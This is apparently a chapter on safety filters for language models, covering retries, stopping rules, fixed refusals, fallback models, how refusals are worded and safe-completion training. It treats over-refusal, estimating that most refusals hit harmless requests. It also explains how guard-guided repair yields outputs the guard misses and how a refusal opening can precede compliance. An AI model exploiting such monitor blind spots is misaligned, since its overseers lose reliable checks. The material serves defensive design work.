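A system that stops at every alarm would lose up to a quarter of its good answers. For a system that retries, a false alarm at token 10 wastes only ten tokens. But under greedy decoding, an unchanged retry produces the same text. If the system samples at random, the same opening can continue in different ways, so the monitor would have to predict the probability that the text becomes unsafe, as a value function does.

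Karnik and Bansal avoid the retry by slightly changing the model's internal state whenever the monitor flags a problem. With backward training, this made between 54% and 85% of the formerly offensive answers inoffensive, depending on the model. They scored these results with the same classifier that defined "offensive" for the monitor. That classifier doesn't measure whether the new text makes sense, and one steered answer contains a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". It would also miss dangerous instructions written in polite language.

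### When a retry satisfies only the guard

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a system that repairs its output until an alarm stops. Their generator produces a short video in seven chunks and shows each one as soon as it is ready. Without a defense, viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 on unsafe prompts.

The defense has two stages, much as FreoStream does. A lightweight guard checks the generator's internal state for every chunk, and if it flags one, a more accurate video model examines the finished frames.

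| Defense | Harmful frames shown | Harmless videos interrupted | Frames examined per harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Guard alone stops the video | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Guard calls the video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Video model checks every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |

Adding the video model to the guard reduced both misses and false alarms. A guard that can stop a video on its own needs a high threshold to avoid interrupting harmless ones, but the threshold can be much lower if an alarm only triggers a further check.

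One schedule that checked only the opening of a video left 3.16 harmful frames on average when violence began immediately, but 32.34 when it began later. Even a very accurate early check can't replace later ones.

Cao and colleagues then tried to repair flagged chunks instead of stopping the video. The system returned to the state before the chunk and regenerated it from the same random noise, while pushing the generator's internal state away from a "harmful" direction. They had calculated this direction from the same activations that the guard reads.

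The repair usually moved chunks to the safe side of the guard's threshold but removed little of the harmful content. Over 359 regenerations, the guard's average score fell from 9.26 to −5.21, and the alarm cleared in 88.3% of cases. The number of harmful frames fell only from 46.25 to 40.74, or by about 12%.

The retry calculation at the start assumed that the filter misses 5% of unsafe texts on every try. That assumption fails when the repair method uses the filter's signals, because the method then tends to produce unsafe outputs that the filter misses. Plain resampling until the filter accepts something also selects for these outputs, though it doesn't target them. A system that retries should therefore have a different checker judge the result, preferably one that examines the finished output.

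In the video study, such a check on every regenerated chunk reduced the harmful frames to 25.09. Replacing the scene description with a safe one, without the extra check, left 36.51. Stopping the video when the guard flagged it left 6.09, far fewer than any of the repairs.

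## When should the system give up, and what should it say?

No retry can succeed from an unrecoverable prefix, so a system that keeps trying never finishes. Every retry scheme therefore needs a stopping rule, and the developer has to decide what the user sees when the system gives up.

### Limits on retrying

The simplest rule is a maximum number of attempts. Suppose the system restarts after every rejection in the nine-string example and gives up after n failed attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 5/9, so the system gives up with probability (5/9)^n. This is 17% for three attempts, 5% for five and 0.3% for ten. The limit doesn't distort the answers the system does give, because the four acceptable texts stay equally likely.

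A limit on attempts only loosely controls how much text the system generates, because attempts differ in length. Five tries take 100 tokens for a 20-token sentence but 3,000 for a 600-token answer. The limit is even looser if it applies separately at each rollback point. With five tries per sentence, the system can write 150 sentences to produce a 30-sentence answer. A budget of tokens or seconds for the whole answer prevents this, although it makes long answers more likely to fail than short ones.

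The system can also stop when the evidence suggests that the prefix is unrecoverable. An automaton can prove this for formal languages, while elsewhere failed retries provide evidence. Suppose that at 80% of rollback points half of all retries pass, and at the other 20% none do. After one failure, the chance that the prefix is recoverable falls to 67%. After three it is 33%, and after five it is 11%, so a sixth attempt would succeed only about one time in 18. A developer could estimate such figures from past retries and stop when another attempt is no longer worthwhile. Stopping early also gives an imperfect filter fewer chances to let unsafe text through.

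### What a fixed refusal guarantees

A fixed refusal is a message the developer wrote beforehand, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." People can review its exact wording and translations before any user sees them, whereas every other fallback produces new text that only an automatic filter can check in time.

The delivery software should insert the apology directly. If the model wrote it one token at a time, a filter that scores the whole text might reject the apology because of the draft before it.

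The review also covers only the message. If the system adds the message to a half-written answer, the output can read "Heat the mixture to 80 degrees and add I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This makes no sense and still includes the first half of the instructions.

Stopping an answer partway keeps the good part of the draft, but also keeps any harmful text that the filter was slow to detect. A shortened answer can also be dangerous because of what is missing. For example, an answer about a medicine might give the usual dose and break off before explaining who shouldn't take it. Cutting back to the last complete sentence makes the text readable but doesn't restore the warning, so the user at least needs to know that the answer is incomplete. Replacing the whole answer avoids both problems, but the user loses everything that was good in the draft.

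Replacing a draft works fully only if the user hasn't seen it, so the system must either hold the text in a hidden buffer or check the complete answer before showing it. Otherwise the software can clear the screen, but the user may have read or copied the text.

### Fixing only the opening

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes a method that checks the prompt before the model writes anything and fixes only the first words of the refusal.

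1. Pair the prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply.
2. Do the same with the reply "Sorry".
3. Compare both gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, using only the groups of parameters that best separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.
4. If both comparisons exceed their thresholds, start the answer with one or two preset refusal tokens, as in "Sorry, I can't", and let the model write the rest.

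The method needs only 20 example prompts and no training. It delayed the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds on the three models tested.

The main comparison is with GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses only "Sure". Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false alarms, but on only one of their datasets. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and ToxicChat contains real conversations with a chatbot. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of prompts.

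| Error | GradSafe | Gradient-Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, false alarms among 250 harmless prompts | 32 | 15 |
| XSTest, misses among 200 harmful prompts | 10 | 18 |
| ToxicChat, false alarms among 4,717 harmless prompts | 79 | 129 |
| ToxicChat, misses among 366 harmful prompts | 123 | 100 |

The published false-alarm rates divide these counts by all the prompts in a dataset, including the harmful ones. On XSTest, the rates are 7.11% for GradSafe and 3.33% for the new method. Dividing by only the harmless prompts would give 12.8% and 6.0%.

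On each dataset, one kind of error fell and the other rose. Changing the threshold would have the same effect, so these results are weak evidence that the second gradient makes the detector better.

The preset opening guarantees the first tokens under any sampling settings, but nothing after them. The model can begin with the required words and still answer the request, as in "Sorry, I can't recommend this, but people usually do it as follows". Chiniya and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't", so any answer with the full preset opening counts as a refusal, whatever comes next.

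The CARE experiments provide better evidence, since a classifier judged the complete answers. Inserting a fixed apology after a rollback made harmful answers less common but didn't eliminate them. Ending the text right after the apology would remove the remaining risk, and the result would be an ordinary fixed refusal.

### What deployed services do

Commercial services usually leave the final message to application developers. When a classifier stops a Claude model, Anthropic's service returns the stop reason "refusal", often with a policy category such as "cyber". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to write their own message for the user. The service reports the response as a success, so an application that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. If the model itself declines a request, the service returns the refusal as ordinary text, without the "refusal"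 stop reason.

Anthropic warns that refusals will continue unless the developer also removes or rephrases the message that triggered the refusal, or clears the conversation history. The history is part of the prefix for the next answer, so leaving it unchanged amounts to retrying from the same bad rollback point.

A refused request usually fails again if it is sent to the same model, so Anthropic's service can automatically transfer it to another. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can let the service choose the second model according to the policy category, or list up to three fallback models to try in order. If every model declines, the application receives the last refusal. For about an hour after a successful transfer, the service normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, which avoids paying for attempts that the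 first model would probably decline.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how the company's own apps handle blocked requests to its Fable models. By default, the apps may send a blocked request about offensive cybersecurity or biology to a less capable Opus model, with a notice to the user. They don't do this for requests to extract the model's reasoning. If the user turns this transfer off, a block pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses another model. Editing may not help if the block was caused by files, search results or other material that the user didn't type, which the classifiers also check.

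Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model according to its abilities, so a less capable model can answer some requests that are dead ends for a more capable one.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service signals filtered output with the finish reason "content_filter". Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to deliver text while the model writes. By default, the service holds each chunk until the filter has checked it. In the faster asynchronous mode, it sends text immediately and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. In the document's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the flagged passage is 991 characters long. The application then has to remove text already on the screen.

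According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked Gemini response produces an error with the code "safety", and the service doesn't return the blocked content. On Google's cloud platform, according to *Safety and content filters*, the filter clears the response and the finish reason is "SAFETY". That filter gives the model no feedback, so a plain retry starts with no information about what went wrong. The adjustable filters are off by default in current Gemini models, but some built-in protections always apply.

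| Service and mode | What happens to text written before the filter fired |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, no transfer | Some may already be on the screen; the developer should discard it |
| Anthropic, transfer while streaming | It stays, and the second model continues from it |
| Anthropic, transfer without streaming | The service drops it, and the second model starts afresh |
| Azure OpenAI, no streaming | The service normally returns none of it |
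| Azure OpenAI, default streaming | Chunks that passed stay visible; the service withholds the rejected chunk |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous streaming | The user may have seen the violation; the application must remove it |
| Gemini API | The service withholds blocked content; an error arrives during streaming |

In Anthropic's streaming transfer, the second model continues the first model's partial answer, which may already lead towards harmful content. The other modes avoid this risk, but streaming transfer lets the answer continue without a visible restart for the user.

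Neither Microsoft nor Google can take back text that an application has already displayed. In the Google developer forum thread *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a developer asks what to do when a document breaks off partway through. According to the reply, the Gemini chat app erases the whole response and tells the user that it can't answer. The reply also suggests stopping there with a short explanation, or starting again with a different prompt or model.

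Developers also need a rule for when the filter itself fails. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, if the filter is down or too slow, the service returns the answer unfiltered and includes an error message that the application should check for. This keeps the service running, but an application that ignores the message may show unsafe text.

A limit on automatic retries doesn't stop a user from resending the request. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, partly to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limits these charges to categories where it measures few false alarms, so that honest users rarely pay for the classifier's mistakes.

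### How people receive a refusal

Many of the people who see a refusal may have asked for nothing harmful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also stops 5% of the harmless ones. It refuses 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so 84% of the refusals are responses to harmless requests. The wording of a refusal therefore matters even when the filter is fairly accurate.

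*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered a related topic, "partial compliance", which gave general information without details that anyone could act on, and a full answer. The study asked 480 people in the United States to imagine a harmless or harmful motive for a request, read a prepared answer, and rate it on several seven-point scales. Each person rated eight answers, for 3,840 ratings in total.

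People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial compliance came second and flat refusals came last. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal. Refusals that gave reasons or offered another topic fell in between, and giving reasons helped most with ratings of transparency. The type of response and whether it matched people's expectations had much more influence on ratings than the imagined motive.

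These ratings measure how people feel about an answer, which is a poor guide to safety. If approval were the only goal, the system would answer everything. The participants were also playing roles, and the requests, such as one for classic jokes, sounded harmless. A flat refusal is especially annoying when the request sounds harmless, so the difference might be smaller for plainly dangerous ones.

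"Partial compliance" also differs from an answer that a filter has cut off. In the study, the researchers prepared complete but vague responses that didn't mention that anything was missing. Users might like them partly because they don't notice the omission. The experiment doesn't test answers that break off, or vague answers that say what was left out.

Zheng and colleagues also found that existing models seldom use partial compliance. Several reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it below the other kinds of refusal. Training with those scores would make a model less likely to use the type of refusal participants preferred.

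A developer can include reasons and still keep the wording fixed. With five policy categories and 20 languages, for example, reviewers would need to approve 100 short messages, each of which could name the general reason and suggest a next step. Naming the exact phrase that triggered the rejection would help an honest user more, but it would also show an attacker what to change.

### Safe completion

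OpenAI trains its models to write a useful answer within the limits of a safety policy, instead of choosing only between full compliance and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe this method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns three kinds of response:

- a full answer to a harmless request
- general information, without operational details, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it
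- a refusal with a short reason and safe alternatives when even a partial answer would break the policy.

In one example, a user asks for the battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed calculations when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures and explained why, then suggested certified equipment and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

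After learning from examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. If a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, it earns 0.1. A useful general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, and a detailed but seriously unsafe one with s = 0 earns nothing.

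Because the reward multiplies the scores, an answer with a minor safety violation can earn a higher reward than a fully compliant one if its added detail is useful enough. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 earns 0.63, slightly more than the fully compliant answer in the example. A filter with a fixed safety threshold could still reject it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They also trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. Safe completion made answers safer when a request had both harmless and harmful uses, and safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. The answers that passed the safety check were also more helpful, and the remaining violations were less severe. The helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so a model can't raise its score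 by giving useful but dangerous ones.

Safe-completion training changes how a model writes its first draft, so it doesn't by itself give a system a way out of a dead end. A developer could use it as a fallback by deleting the rejected draft and asking a model trained this way for a new answer.

Some requests still call for a plain refusal. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user says they intend to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could otherwise provide. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a later approach that keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes the boundary clearer to the user than a vague partial answer would, but the model still writes new text that needs checking.

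Suppose 2% of the new answers are unsafe, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. About 93% of users then get a safe and possibly useful answer, nearly 7% still get a fixed refusal, and one in 1,000 gets unsafe text. Sending everyone the fixed refusal would eliminate the unsafe text, but no one would get an answer. The share of unsafe answers would probably be higher than 2%, because only requests that have already led to a dead end reach this stage.
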